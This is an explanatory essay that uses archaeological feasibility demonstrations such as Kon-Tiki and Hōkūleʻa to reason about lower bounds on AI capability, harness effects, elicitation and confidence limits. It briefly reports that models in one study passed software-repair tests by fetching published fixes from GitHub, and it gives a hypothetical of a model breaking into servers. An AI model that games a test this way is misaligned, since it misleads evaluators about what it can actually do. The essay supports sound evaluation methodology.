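# Feasibility demonstrations under restricted means, from Kon-Tiki and Stonehenge to lower bounds on AI capability

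## Background: reconstruction trials and AI capability tests

A feasibility demonstration is an attempt to show that a feat is possible by performing it under a stated limit on what the performers may use. The limit can cover materials, tools, knowledge, outside help, time and money, and whatever remains available is the permitted means. Archaeologists run such demonstrations to find out what people of the past could have done with their own equipment. *Kon-Tiki Experiments* (Novick, Currie and colleagues, 2019) names the whole type after its best-known case, the voyage of the balsa raft Kon-Tiki across the Pacific in 1947. People who test AI models do something that looks similar. They withhold tools, internet access, computing power or the space in which a model writes out its reasoning, and record what the model still achieves.

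### Reconstruction trials in archaeology

Experimental archaeologists copy ancient objects, structures and processes and test the copies. In *Experimental Archaeology*, an essay from the Scottish antiquaries' proceedings for 1966–67, Coles divided the work into making the copies and using them to find out what the originals could do. In *Testing times*, Dilley says a reconstruction counts as experimental archaeology only if it has fixed conditions, controls and a question, such as whether polishing a stone axe made it better at felling trees.

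The first farmers of Central Europe, in the sixth millennium BC, built longhouses from large timbers. They mounted their stone blades as adzes, with the cutting edge at right angles to the handle, and at least one specialist doubted that anyone ever felled a tree with such a tool. In March 2011, volunteers in a Bavarian wood tried it on an oak 42 centimetres thick. *Field Trials in Neolithic Woodworking* reports that the job took well over eight hours over three days, and that the group broke blades and handles and mended one handle with epoxy glue. A year later, with better handles and some practice, they felled a 55-centimetre oak in less than five hours, with up to three of them working at once. One man with a copy of a Roman steel axe felled a comparable tree in a little over an hour.

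Stone adzes can therefore fell large oaks, despite the earlier doubt. The timings are much less informative. The group cut through more than two and a half times as much wood per hour in the second year as in the first, and concluded that timings mostly reflect "the skill (and fitness) of the worker". Times from other trials vary just as widely. The French Ministry of Culture's *Felling the trees* gives thirty minutes to an hour for a 20-centimetre willow felled with a replica stone axe, while Coles reports Danish trials in which oaks of nearly 30 centimetres came down in half an hour.

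The Archaeological Institute of America describes the aim as working with the same materials, techniques and strategies "believed to have been employed in the past". One reason to insist on old tools is that a chainsaw would show nothing about adzes. (The Bavarian group did use a chainsaw on one oak in 2012, but only to get timber for a carpentry trial.) Coles gave other reasons. Many experimenters of the time made a small part of an object with a stone axe and finished the rest with modern equipment. They could not reliably estimate the time for the whole job from that small part. The modern tools may also have left the wrong surface, since good steel crushes wood and bone in its own way. The experimenters also lost the tool wear that a full job would have produced, which an archaeologist could have compared under a microscope with the wear on ancient blades.

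ScARF's *Experimental archaeology*, a short account for Scottish researchers, says that experiments can help archaeologists understand how people might have done something but can never show precisely how they did it. This limit applies even to trials that keep strictly to the old methods.

### Testing an AI model

The AI in the tests discussed here is a language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text that takes in text, called the prompt, and produces more text. By itself the model cannot open a file, run a program or look at a web page. To do these things it needs tools, which are outside functions such as a browser or a command line. The model uses a tool by writing a request that other software carries out. That software is the harness, which many authors call a scaffold. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, count three things as parts of the harness: the standing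 instructions at the start of the prompt, the tools, and the management of the context, meaning how much of the earlier work the model sees again.

These parts work in a loop, which *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces for programs that repair software. The harness sends the model the task, instructions and a list of tools. The model replies with reasoning and a request, such as to run a test. The harness runs the test, adds the result to the record and sends the record back. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit. The model keeps nothing between steps and has only what the harness puts into the next prompt, so a long job can fail because the harness cut text the model still needed.

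Each try at a task is called an attempt, and a grader, often another program, checks the result. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent, where the grader should check the database for a reservation rather than rely on the agent's message to the customer. The score is usually the share of tasks passed. A model's results usually vary between attempts, so the score also depends on how many attempts the tester allows and how the tester counts them. If a model has a 75 per cent chance of passing on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it will pass all three of three attempts about 42 per cent of the time and at least one of them about 98 per cent of the time.

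Testers restrict the permitted means for reasons an archaeologist would recognise. Liu and Han tested whether models could repair faults in public software projects, and gave them web access in early runs. Two families of models fetched the published repair from the code-sharing site GitHub in 71 per cent of their attempts. Passing that way shows that a model can find a repair, but the test was meant to measure whether it could produce one. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off network access.

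The harness complicates all this, as an invented task shows. A folder holds 300 delivery notes from a timber yard, and the model must state how many oak planks longer than four metres arrived in March. The first harness offers no tools and pastes all 300 notes into the prompt. The model tallies them in writing and gets the right total in two attempts out of ten. The second harness leaves the notes in the folder and offers a command line. The model writes a short program to do the counting and gets the right total in nine attempts out of ten. The model, task and grader are the same in both cases. With only five notes in the folder, the model is right every time under the first harness, but under the second it still opens the wrong folder in one attempt out of ten, so the harness with fewer aids produces the higher score.

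Real differences of this kind exist, though their size is in dispute. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software-repair tasks. The model scored 45.9 per cent under a standardised harness and 55.4 per cent under Anthropic's own product, Claude Code. The paper argues that among leading models on long tasks, the harness often matters more than the model. Liu and Han are more sceptical. They ran seven models in three harnesses, then reran the same combinations with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness altered the outcome of about 13 per cent of tasks at the median, and so did a plain rerun. No harness led consistently. METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI models can complete, reports a similar result in *Measuring time horizon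 using Claude Code and Codex* (2026). Two specialised commercial harnesses did no better than METR's own simpler ones with the two models it tried.

Much of the disagreement is probably noise. Most published comparisons use a single run per combination, and Liu and Han cite a study in which the scores of ten identical runs on a related benchmark varied by up to six points. A gap of nine and a half points is larger than that, so the harness very likely accounts for some of it. But a gap measured with one model is weak evidence about the next. In Liu and Han's results, the harness OpenCode trailed by eight to nine points with one model and led another harness by fourteen with a different model.

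### Elicitation, lower bounds and upper bounds

Elicitation means trying to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools, harnesses, repeated attempts or further training. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a guide from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists some common techniques, such as writing prompts that break a task into parts, giving the model access to a command line or the internet, picking the best of several answers, and having several copies of the model criticise one another. The guide cites research that found the gains comparable to those from training a model with five to twenty times as much computing power. A tester who skips elicitation may badly underestimate what a determined user could get out of the same model. The Bavarian volunteers did something similar when they reset the handles and practised between their first and second years.

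Elicitation can also overstate a model's ability. If testers adjust their prompts until the model does well on a particular set of tasks, the final score partly reflects those adjustments. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government evaluators, therefore recommends that testers tune their prompts on one part of the tasks and report results only from another part, which they have not looked at while tuning.

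A lower bound is a level that the true capability certainly reaches or exceeds, and an upper bound is a level that it certainly does not exceed. The second Bavarian oak set a lower bound on what stone adzes can do, because a few modern amateurs used them to fell a 55-centimetre oak in under five hours. It did not set an upper bound, since skilled people may well have been faster. A faster felling within a year had already shown that the eight hours taken in 2011 were not the best the tools allow. Likewise, in the timber-yard example, the model's two right answers in ten under the first harness did not set an upper bound on what it could do.

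Evaluators do not always distinguish upper bounds from lower bounds. NAAIMES uses "upper bound" for the best performance a tester can find by changing prompts from run to run. Strictly, the best performance anyone has yet got from a model is still a lower bound on its capability. To call it an upper bound, evaluators would need some reason to think that no better prompt, tool or harness exists.

### From few aids to more

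Archaeologists restrict their tools to match those of the people they study, who had nothing better. But AI testers who take aids away from a model are often interested in users who will have more aids than the test allowed. It therefore matters to them whether a model that succeeds with few aids can do at least as much with more.

Unlike a woodcutter who can fell an oak with a stone adze and is then given a steel axe, an AI system that is given more tools can fail at tasks it could do before. Each tool added to the harness puts more text into the prompt and creates another way to go wrong. Zhang and colleagues list a case from the software company Vercel in which cutting the tools from fifteen to two raised success from 80 to 100 per cent. In Liu and Han's results, the deficit of eight to nine points was associated with replies that hit a length limit, after which OpenCode did not let the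 model continue. A steady overall score also does not prove that a system still solves the same tasks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports that a change of harness can alter which tasks a system solves without improving its overall score.

A weaker claim is more defensible. A success with few aids still counts towards what the model can do under the best available arrangement, because whoever adds aids can usually remove them. It does not guarantee that the model will succeed in any particular harness with more aids.

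The comparison between archaeological trials and AI tests is an analogy and needs testing. Its most obvious weak point is that harnesses change all the time, while the tools of 2500 BC no longer do. Ben Sghaier and colleagues found that five programming harnesses each averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week. A score can therefore go out of date even though the model has stayed the same, as has happened with scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games.

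Two facts weaken this contrast. First, frequent changes to a harness do not necessarily change its results much. Ben Sghaier and colleagues ran 35 successive releases of one harness with the same model and found no statistically significant gain in tasks solved, though the later releases used nearly twice as much text. Second, replicas also change. Nobody has yet found an original handle for the heavy felling adzes, so the Bavarian group shaped theirs to suit their own way of working, and they concede that the resulting tool proves nothing about how Neolithic woodcutters worked. Still, the adzes had one original handle design, or a few, and an excavation may find an example, whereas testers have no original harness to approximate.

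Repeating an old trial is also harder with AI. A craftsman can grind another adze from the same kind of rock in any year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that when METR moved to new testing software and a new set of tasks, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the rest were no longer publicly available, and others, such as GPT-3, would have needed significant changes to the harness. For the 14, the new estimates mostly fell within the old margins of error.

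## What one success shows: the Kon-Tiki voyage

Thor Heyerdahl, a Norwegian explorer, believed that people from South America were the first to settle Polynesia, the islands between Hawaiʻi, New Zealand and Easter Island. Specialists had several reasons to reject the idea, including doubts that a raft could survive the crossing. The only vessel in which ancient Peruvians might have made it was a raft of balsa, a very light wood. Solsvik (2025), in *A Norwegian Viking in the World of Science*, traces these doubts to a 1932 paper in which Samuel Lothrop said that balsa rafts had to dry out on shore at least every two weeks, or they would soak up water and sink. A voyage to Polynesia would take months, so most scholars saw no point in looking for evidence that anyone had made one.

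In his full theory, first published in 1941, Heyerdahl proposed two migrations to Polynesia. In the first, around AD 500, light-skinned people from the Lake Titicaca region sailed rafts to the Marquesas and Easter Island, where they carved the stone statues. Centuries later, a second people, of Asian origin, arrived by canoe from British Columbia by way of Hawaiʻi. The racial part of the theory answered a puzzle of the time, which was how Polynesians, whom many academics classed as partly "Caucasian", could have come through the islands of darker-skinned Melanesia. Solsvik points out that this classification had largely created the puzzle. Heyerdahl's more durable argument was geographical. The trade winds and the main ocean current both run from South America towards Polynesia, and he thought they would have stopped anyone from sailing in from the Asian side.

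### The raft, the landfall and the modern aids

The Kon-Tiki was a raft of nine balsa logs lashed with rope, with a bamboo deck and cabin, a square sail and a steering oar. The builders used no metal. Five Norwegians and a Swede left Callao, Peru, on 28 April 1947 and covered about 6,900 kilometres in 101 days at sea.

The Kon-Tiki raft landed on Raroia, an atoll in the Tuamotu Archipelago, and Heyerdahl (1947) reported from there in *Kon-Tiki Trip Ends on Pacific Reef; Party Safe After 4,000-Mile Drift*. Novick and colleagues wrongly write that it reached Rapa Nui (Easter Island), which is about 3,600 kilometres from Raroia. At the half-way mark, on 11 June, the raft was at almost the same longitude as Easter Island but some 2,300 kilometres north of it. The crew first sighted land on 30 July and drifted another 260 miles. They then spent three days trying to get round the Raroia reef before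 the surf threw them onto it on 7 August. The waves smashed the cabin and carried away the mast and the steering oar, but the main logs held together.

The mistake matters because a demonstration like this is useful only if we state accurately what it showed. Heyerdahl showed that a balsa raft could get from Peru to the Tuamotus. Easter Island is much further south and is a small target. Two balsa rafts sailed there from Peru in 43 days in 2015. The claim that Novick and colleagues credit to Heyerdahl is therefore true, but other people showed it, 68 years after his voyage.

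Heyerdahl was stricter about the raft than about its equipment, which he considered incidental because he was testing the raft. The Ashburton Guardian's *Pacific Crossing On Raft; Scientists To Make Attempt* (1947) listed the modern conveniences just before departure: iron rations, United States Army sun cream, anti-exposure suits and a radio for daily weather reports. The crew also had charts, a sextant, watches, metal knives and more than a thousand litres of drinking water, most of it in cans. A Peruvian navy tug towed the raft about 80 kilometres out to sea to clear coastal shipping.

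Heyerdahl was right as far as Lothrop's objection goes, because neither a radio nor tinned food stops balsa from soaking up water. Lothrop readily accepted the result and began to build a scale model of the raft. The Finnish scholar Rafael Karsten did not accept it, and thought that the crossing was a hoax or that modern technology must have kept the raft afloat. The modern aids matter more to whether a prehistoric crew could have left the coast of Peru and reached Polynesia alive. Such a crew had no tug, had to carry or catch all their food, and did not know that there were islands ahead. Heyerdahl's men caught plenty of fish and carried some of their water in bamboo, so they might well have managed without the cans, but they did not try.

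The Kon-Tiki's crew could not steer as well as the indigenous South American sailors who came before them. Those sailors used *guaras*, boards that they pushed down or pulled up between the logs to change how the raft met the water. The Kon-Tiki Museum's *How Kon-Tiki launched a worldwide age of experimental seafaring* explains that nobody on the Kon-Tiki fully understood this system, and that the boards stayed essentially fixed. The raft went more or less where the wind and current took it. In 2006 the crew of another balsa raft, the Tangaroa, learned to work nine adjustable guaras, steered without a conventional rudder and reached Polynesia in 70 days. The Kon-Tiki's 101-day crossing is therefore weak evidence of the best that such rafts could do.

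### Existence, competence and responsibility

Novick and colleagues use a distinction from nineteenth-century philosophy of science to assess what the voyage added to the case for Heyerdahl's theory. Someone who explains an event by a cause has to show that the cause exists, that it can produce an effect of that type (competence), and that it did produce the particular effect in question (responsibility).

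Call the balsa raft C. Let E be the type of event in which people arrive in eastern Polynesia from South America, and let e be one event of that type, the supposed first settlement around AD 500. Heyerdahl needed three claims:

1. C existed in ancient Peru.
2. C can produce an event of type E.
3. C produced e.

Nobody disputed the first claim, and Spanish conquistadors had left drawings of the rafts. The voyage established the second by producing one event of type E, the arrival of six Scandinavians in August 1947, which the raft plainly caused. It doesn't establish whether a raft caused any other arrival. The third claim also requires that the first settlers made such a journey.

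This explains both why the voyage was worth making and why it could not finish the argument. If balsa rafts always sank after two weeks, no raft could have settled Polynesia, and nobody would have needed to dig a single trench to find out. A proof of incompetence kills a hypothesis outright. A proof of competence only keeps it alive, alongside every other hypothesis whose cause is also up to the job. Novick and colleagues describe the situation that calls for a trial in just these terms: researchers want to know what caused a particular event, they have a candidate that they know existed, and they do not know whether it was capable of the effect. (A failed voyage would not have proved incompetence, because bad luck can sink a good raft.)

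### General and specific projection

Projection means applying a trial's result to cases outside the trial. Novick and colleagues distinguish two kinds. In a general projection, researchers conclude that the cause also operates outside the trial, without saying where. In a specific projection, they conclude that the cause produced a particular effect outside the trial. Specific projections are much harder to support, as an experiment on sea urchins shows.

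Rocks in the Doushantuo formation, more than 580 million years old, contain tiny fossils that may be animal embryos. If so, they are among the best evidence of how animals developed before most major animal groups appeared. But dead marine embryos normally decompose in seawater within hours, which seems far too quick for minerals to preserve them. In 2006 Elizabeth Raff and colleagues put sea urchin embryos into oxygen-free water with a chemical that suppressed the proteins that break embryos down. Early embryos, still inside the envelope that forms at fertilisation, kept their shape for three weeks. Slightly later ones survived in worse condition, and embryos that had already hatched did not survive. Because the objection was about decay, Raff's group did not have to make a fossil, only to show that an embryo could last long enough for fossilisation to begin.

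From this they inferred that early embryos sometimes last long enough in nature to become fossils. The inference needed its own evidence, because conditions on the sea bed differ from those in a laboratory dish. They argued that their chemical was a fair stand-in for hydrogen sulphide, which would have created such conditions in ancient oceans. They cited pyrite in the fossils as a sign that the gas had been present, and they reasoned from the family tree of animals that early species probably had the protective envelope too. If any of these arguments is wrong, the three-week laboratory result may not apply to the sea bed.

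A specific projection would be that the Doushantuo fossils are embryos, which Raff's group mostly did not claim. It would have to explain the fossils better than other researchers' interpretations of them as giant sulphur bacteria, single-celled organisms that form cysts, or algae. A general projection does not have to do this, because embryos can turn into fossils in some places even if bacteria leave similar fossils in others.

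General projections have their own weakness, because nobody can list every difference between a trial and the world. Raff's results implied that an embryo's size should not affect its preservation, yet the known fossils are biased by size. We cannot tell from the experiment alone whether some condition on the ancient sea bed differed from those in the laboratory, something later destroyed the smaller fossils, or the collected fossils are a poor sample.

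### Why the voyage did not establish settlement from South America

The Kon-Tiki voyage makes it reasonable to conclude that ancient rafts could have survived the crossing, though there is some doubt about whether their crews would have. The raft's wood and basic design were close to the originals, and the prevailing winds and current had presumably not changed much in 1,500 years.

Heyerdahl's theory went beyond what the voyage showed, and other evidence contradicted it. Finney (1992), in *Founding the Polynesian Voyaging Society; Building Hōkūle‘a*, describes what archaeologists found when they began to dig island by island. A trail of distinctive decorated pottery called Lapita runs from the Bismarck Archipelago, off New Guinea, to Fiji, Tonga and Samoa, where its makers arrived in about 1500 BC by Finney's dating. Further finds continue the trail eastwards. In hundreds of Polynesian excavations,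 nobody had found an ancient artefact that came directly from the Americas. Polynesian languages belong to a family rooted in Southeast Asia, and Solsvik, who works at the Kon-Tiki Museum, adds that DNA from early Lapita skeletons in Vanuatu shows links with Taiwan. He describes Heyerdahl's main theory as disproven.

In 1961, the Pacific Science Congress passed a resolution naming South America, along with Southeast Asia, as a major source of information about the peoples of the Pacific. Excavated evidence could not yet conclusively refute an early settlement from the east. By Solsvik's account, Lapita pottery, including a find in Samoa in 1973, largely resolved the question. That evidence came from excavation, and further raft voyages could not have replaced it.

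Heyerdahl's argument required both that rafts could drift west from Peru and that canoes could not sail east against the trade winds. The Kon-Tiki voyage could test only the first claim.

Scholars disagree about how far Heyerdahl himself overreached. Novick and colleagues think he arguably did go from showing that ancient South Americans could have made the journey to concluding that they had, at least in his popular writing. Solsvik says he acknowledged that the voyage didn't prove they had. Heyerdahl's 1947 dispatch gives some support to the first reading, because he wrote in it that pre-Inca voyagers "are believed to have drifted" to Polynesia, though few specialists believed this at the time.

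### David Lewis and Hōkūleʻa

By the 1960s the argument had turned to a different sceptic, Andrew Sharp, a civil servant turned historian in New Zealand. He accepted that the Polynesians had come from the west but thought they had arrived by accident, in canoes that storms had blown off course. He considered their boats and navigation too poor for long planned voyages.

David Lewis, a doctor and sailor, tested the navigation in 1965 by sailing from Tahiti to New Zealand via Rarotonga without instruments. In *Wind Wave Star Bird*, Lewis (1974) describes steering towards stars as they set in the south-west, using the sun and ocean swells as further guides, and following a traditional instruction to sail a little to the left of the setting sun in November. His boat was a modern catamaran, so the voyage did not test an ancient vessel. A safety officer in the other hull followed the course by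 modern methods. *Making landfalls in the Pacific*, a review of one of his books, reports that Lewis made some important miscalculations on the 2,239-mile journey and let her intervene once.

Lewis's conclusion, which Novick and colleagues hold up as a model, was modest. He wrote that the voyage had "done nothing to prove" whether the old Māori made long deliberate voyages, or any at all. He claimed only that methods like theirs were "accurate enough to render the major traditional voyages navigationally quite feasible", and he kept this claim about the competence of a method separate from any claim about history.

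Sharp had already argued in *Polynesian Navigation and Logic* that such trials could have no bearing on prehistoric discovery, because a modern navigator knows that the island exists and where it is. Sharp had a point about first discoveries, since an explorer who does not know that New Zealand is there cannot set a course for it. The objection is much weaker against later journeys between islands that people already knew, and Lewis called traditional voyages of this kind feasible.

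The American anthropologist Ben Finney and the Polynesian Voyaging Society went further and rebuilt the vessel as well. Their double-hulled canoe, Hōkūleʻa, matches an ancient one in performance, though not in all its materials. The official purpose of its first long voyage was to show that such a canoe could make the two-way journeys of Hawaiian tradition without instruments. According to the Polynesian Voyaging Society's *Canoe Building*, it left Maui on 1 May 1976 and reached Tahiti on 4 June. The navigator, Mau Piailug, came from Micronesia, where people still used the old techniques. He then flew home, and the crew had to navigate back to Hawaiʻi by modern means, so the voyage demonstrated only the outward journey without instruments. Finney reports that Nainoa Thompson, a Hawaiian, completed the demonstration in 1980 by guiding the canoe to Tahiti and back without instruments.

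These voyages were evidence against Sharp's view. Finney (1992), in *Voyaging into Polynesia's Past*, acknowledges that they did not test Heyerdahl's claim about the trade winds, because the route between Hawaiʻi and Tahiti runs north and south, across the winds rather than into them. To test it, the crew had to sail from Samoa to Tahiti, more than 1,200 miles roughly upwind. A double canoe has to zigzag about 3.9 miles to gain one mile directly to windward, whereas a racing yacht needs about 1.4. Thompson therefore used spells of westerly wind, a method the Tahitian navigator Tupaʻia had described to Captain Cook in the eighteenth century.

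The canoe's 1986 voyage showed that the trade winds are not a permanent barrier to sailing east. It left Samoa on 7 July, sailed south on the trade winds, and turned east when a trough of low pressure came through, holding that course for as long as the favourable winds lasted. It reached Aitutaki in the Cook Islands in eight and a half days. The second leg, from Rarotonga to Tahiti in August, took almost nine days, and the westerlies were so persistent that the crew worried about being blown past Tahiti.

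Thompson was lucky with the weather. Records from Rarotonga suggest that winter westerlies are that frequent in only about one year in ten. But settlers had centuries to wait for a good year, and the westerlies of the southern summer, which Thompson had avoided because of the risk of tropical storms, are more regular. Modern crews can be cautious. Big Island Now's *Moananuiākea Voyage update* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the Society added a year to Hōkūleʻa's current voyage because of a possible strong El Niño. Finney, however, thought that ancient navigators who wanted to go east probably put to sea during such events, when westerlies can blow across Polynesia for weeks.

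Hōkūleʻa's voyages show that people could have settled Polynesia by canoe, but like the Kon-Tiki's voyage, they don't by themselves show that it happened that way. Finney's account is better supported than Heyerdahl's because it agrees with the pottery, the languages and the sailing directions that Tupaʻia gave to Cook, while Heyerdahl's contradicts most of this evidence. Computer simulations of drifting canoes also supported Finney's account, because they suggested that drift alone was very unlikely to have carried people across the widest gaps.

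### What DNA shows about contact

Heyerdahl was right that Polynesians and South Americans met before Europeans arrived, a claim most scholars had rejected for decades. Novick and colleagues cite a 2014 genetic study as support, and Solsvik summarises the later work. In 2020 Ioannidis and colleagues reported a Native American contribution to the DNA of Polynesian populations. They traced the earliest mixing to Fatu Hiva, in the Marquesas, and dated it to around AD 1150. A later study of ancient genomes from Easter Island also found contact with the Americas before Europeans came. Solsvik now treats a meeting in the twelfth or thirteenth century as beyond dispute.

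The sweet potato had long been evidence for the same conclusion, since it is a South American plant that Polynesians grew before Europeans arrived. That evidence is now weaker, because a 2018 analysis suggested that the plant reached Polynesia before people did. Solsvik thinks that question needs more research.

This evidence falls well short of Heyerdahl's theory that South Americans were the first people in Polynesia and arrived around AD 500. The genetic studies show that some South American ancestry entered a population whose main origins lie in the west, more than six centuries after his date. The genetic date is also earlier than current archaeological estimates for the settlement of Fatu Hiva. The mixing may have happened somewhere else, or archaeologists may not have found the earliest sites.

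DNA also cannot show which kind of boat made the crossing. The meeting may have taken place on a Pacific island or on the coast of South America. A balsa raft could have carried South Americans west, as the Kon-Tiki showed, or a Polynesian canoe could have gone east and come back with passengers. The canoe is probably the better explanation, because Polynesians were already making long return voyages and knew how to sail against the prevailing winds. Novick and colleagues call the evidence for rafts equivocal. So although the meeting almost certainly happened and a raft could have made it possible, we still don't know whether one did.

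### Competence, responsibility and tendency in AI models

The same distinctions apply to AI models. Suppose testers give a model a command line but no internet access, and it breaks into a practice server in one of twenty attempts. The model can therefore do this with that harness, and anyone who argued that it couldn't was wrong, as Lothrop was. Now suppose that a month later someone breaks into a hospital's server by the same method. The test shows that the model could have been responsible, but so could other models and many people. To find out who was responsible, investigators would need evidence from the hospital case, such as records of what the model did that night.

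A model known to be capable of writing a correct repair may still copy one during a test, so its success doesn't necessarily come from that ability. Some of the models that fetched published repairs in Liu and Han's early runs could probably have repaired some of the same faults unaided. Testers have an advantage over archaeologists here, since they can usually read the model's requests and see where the repair came from.

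People who use AI models also care about what a model tends to do, which hardly mattered for the Kon-Tiki. Heyerdahl's theory needed only a few successful crossings in many centuries, so a raft that usually sank might have been good enough. A hospital that lets a model handle its appointments needs it to get them right nearly every time. A model may also be able to do something dangerous, such as break into servers, yet never do it unless somebody asks.

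Like Raff's group, testers who want to generalize from a single success to ordinary use need evidence that the trial resembles the target. For a model, that means similar tasks, instructions, tools and numbers of attempts. If the testers allowed twenty attempts and used a grader to pick out the one that worked, while users get one attempt and no grader, the success was real but most users will not see it.

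## How a success becomes a lower bound

A model that breaks into a practice server in one of twenty attempts can evidently do it. Testers usually also want to estimate how often the model could succeed and how much help it would need. To put a number on either, they first have to decide what the number measures. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that a benchmark score is an inference rather than a direct measurement, because anyone who treats it as evidence of capability assumes some theory of what being capable means. They want evaluators to state that theory.

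### Capability as the best achievable result

For feasibility demonstrations, a natural theory is that a model's capability is the best that anyone could get out of it under the stated limits. Let M be a model, T a task and B the permitted means. A procedure is one complete way of running the model on the task, including the prompt, the harness, the number of attempts and the rule for picking a final answer. C(M, T, B) is then the highest probability of success that M can reach on T by any procedure that someone could build from B. (C now stands for capability, not for Heyerdahl's raft.)

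Nobody can calculate C directly, because that would mean trying every possible procedure. But two results follow from the definition:

1. Any procedure that somebody has tried gives a lower bound. If a procedure built from B succeeds with probability p, the highest probability among all such procedures cannot be less than p. So C(M, T, B) ≥ p.
2. Adding means cannot lower C. Suppose B′ contains everything in B and something more. Whatever procedure people could build from B, they could also build from B′ by leaving the extra things unused. The best procedure from B is still available, so C(M, T, B′) ≥ C(M, T, B).

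Together they mean that a bound from one trial holds for every larger set of means. In the timber-yard example, the model totalled five delivery notes correctly every time without tools, but only nine times in ten with a procedure that used a command line. Allowing a command line still doesn't lower C, the success rate of the best available procedure, because the tester can paste the notes into the prompt and leave the command line switched off.

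### When the bound carries over

The bound carries over only if the model's weights, the numbers set in training, stay the same. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models in three harnesses on GAIA, a set of questions that test general assistants on web search, file reading and multi-step reasoning. On the harder of the two levels, a harness that divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater beat a simple loop with Anthropic's three models, but not with Google's or OpenAI's. A lower bound for one model therefore doesn't establish one for another. The weights behind a model's name can also change. Google offered its model only as a preview, which Starace could not pin to a fixed version.

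The task and the scoring have to stay the same too. If a new grader accepts any total within five planks of the right one, the task is easier, and the model's score under that grader is not a lower bound on its score under the old one.

The second result applies only if whoever builds the procedure is free to decline the extra tools. It does not apply if a product puts the description of every tool into every prompt, because the tester then cannot restore the shorter prompt. It also does not apply if the new tools come with less time or money, because B′ then lacks something that B had.

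Finally, the trial must not have had a hidden aid. If a success depended on an aid outside B, the bound holds only for sets of means that include that aid. The models that fetched published repairs from GitHub showed what they could do with a published repair available. GAIA carries a similar risk because the answers to the questions Starace used are public. Starace planned a further test on questions with secret answers but did not run it.

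### How far a score can lie below capability

In Starace's results, one model scored lower in richer harnesses mostly because of a software fault. On GAIA's easier level, Claude Opus 4.7 did best in the simple loop and scored 13 points lower in the worst of the three harnesses. The fault cut some attempts short, and Starace counted these as wrong answers. Without them, the gap between the best and worst harness was 3 points.

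On the harder level, the same correction instead widened the gap for Opus from 14 points to 28, with the simple loop scoring lowest. A tester who had run only the simple loop would have reported a valid lower bound 28 points below the same model's score in another harness. Starace also cites a study by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33 per cent on a set of software repairs with light elicitation and 62.2 per cent with more.

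These are gaps between procedures, and they don't show that C differs between the sets of tools. The sets overlapped, but neither contained the other. The simple loop had a full web browser, while the other two harnesses had web search and a text editor. Somebody could have built a planner with a browser, and nobody knows how well it would have done.

On the harder level, Opus gained more from the elaborate harnesses than Anthropic's weaker models did, although Starace had predicted before testing that the choice of harness would matter less for more capable models. Testers therefore can't assume that the gap between score and capability will close as models improve. The gap may also differ between models in the same study. According to Starace, METR's researchers spent two to three weeks of engineering time tuning harnesses for two of their models and much less on the others. If tests show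 that one model can score at least 60 per cent and another at least 50, the second may still be the more capable.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) treats its scores as a conservative lower bound because more elaborate search methods might do better. It used one simple harness, gave the models more text to work with and let them resubmit answers. *Frontier Lag* (2026) goes further, and holds that a capability claim with no account of the elicitation is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". That is slightly too strong for a success, because a success by unstated means still gives a lower bound for people who have every means available. But they can't tell from it how little would have been enough.

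### A second bound, on the means

One success sets a lower bound on what is achievable and an upper bound on the means the task requires. The upper bound gets tighter as the demonstrators use less.

Heyerdahl's crew on the Kon-Tiki carried more than a thousand litres of drinking water, so their success shows only that a crew needs no more than that. In 1973 the Spanish explorer Vital Alsar took three balsa rafts from Ecuador to Australia. Tao (2020) interviewed one of the navigators, Luis Guevara, in *las balsas the worlds longest raft journey*. The crews packed water for several weeks and then drank rain they caught in buckets. They also steered with guaras instead of a rudder. The voyage lasted nearly six months, so a crew evidently doesn't need to carry months of water on that route, at least in a year with enough rain.

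Neither bound shows which of the means mattered. *Long Raft Voyage*, a newspaper report from April 1959, describes a Peruvian navy tug towing the raft La Cantuta II out of Callao to release it about 80 miles off the coast. The raft later reached Polynesia. It might have done so without the tug, but the voyage can't show that it would have. Somebody has to repeat the trial without a tug to find out.

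Sets of means also can't always be ranked from less to more. Suppose one raft has a tug but little water, and another has plenty of water but no tug. A success with one gives no lower bound for the other, but it does give one for a raft with both a tug and plenty of water.

### Confidence limits

Testers have to infer a procedure's true success rate, p, from a count, such as seven successes in ten attempts, that depends partly on luck. A common lower bound on p is the one-sided 95 per cent confidence limit. If a procedure succeeded x times in n independent attempts, the limit is the value of p at which the chance of x or more successes would be exactly 5 per cent. At any lower rate, x or more successes would be less likely. Testers who always follow this rule will set the limit above the true rate at most 5 per cent of the time.

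Three cases show how much the counts matter:

- One success in one attempt: the chance of this is p, so the limit is 5 per cent.
- Ten successes in ten attempts: the chance is p¹⁰, which equals 0.05 when p is about 74 per cent.
- One success in twenty attempts: the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)²⁰, which equals 0.05 when p is about 0.26 per cent.

A success at the first attempt is stronger evidence than one success in twenty attempts. A tester who reports the success but omits nineteen failures raises the lower bound on the success rate about twentyfold.

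The Kon-Tiki's single crossing supports a success rate of at least 5 per cent for rafts and crews like it. That was enough to answer Lothrop, whose argument implied a rate of practically zero, but not to show that the voyage was safe. Showing with the same confidence that a procedure succeeds at least 95 per cent of the time takes 59 successes without a failure.

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, and they often aren't. Starace gave each model three attempts at each of 53 questions on the easier level, or 159 attempts per harness. But a model that gets a question right once is likely to get it right again, so these attempts provide less information than 159 independent ones would. To account for this, Starace calculated the margins of error by drawing whole questions at random, keeping each question's three attempts together.

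### Success within several attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p at 5 per cent and k at 32, it is about 81 per cent.

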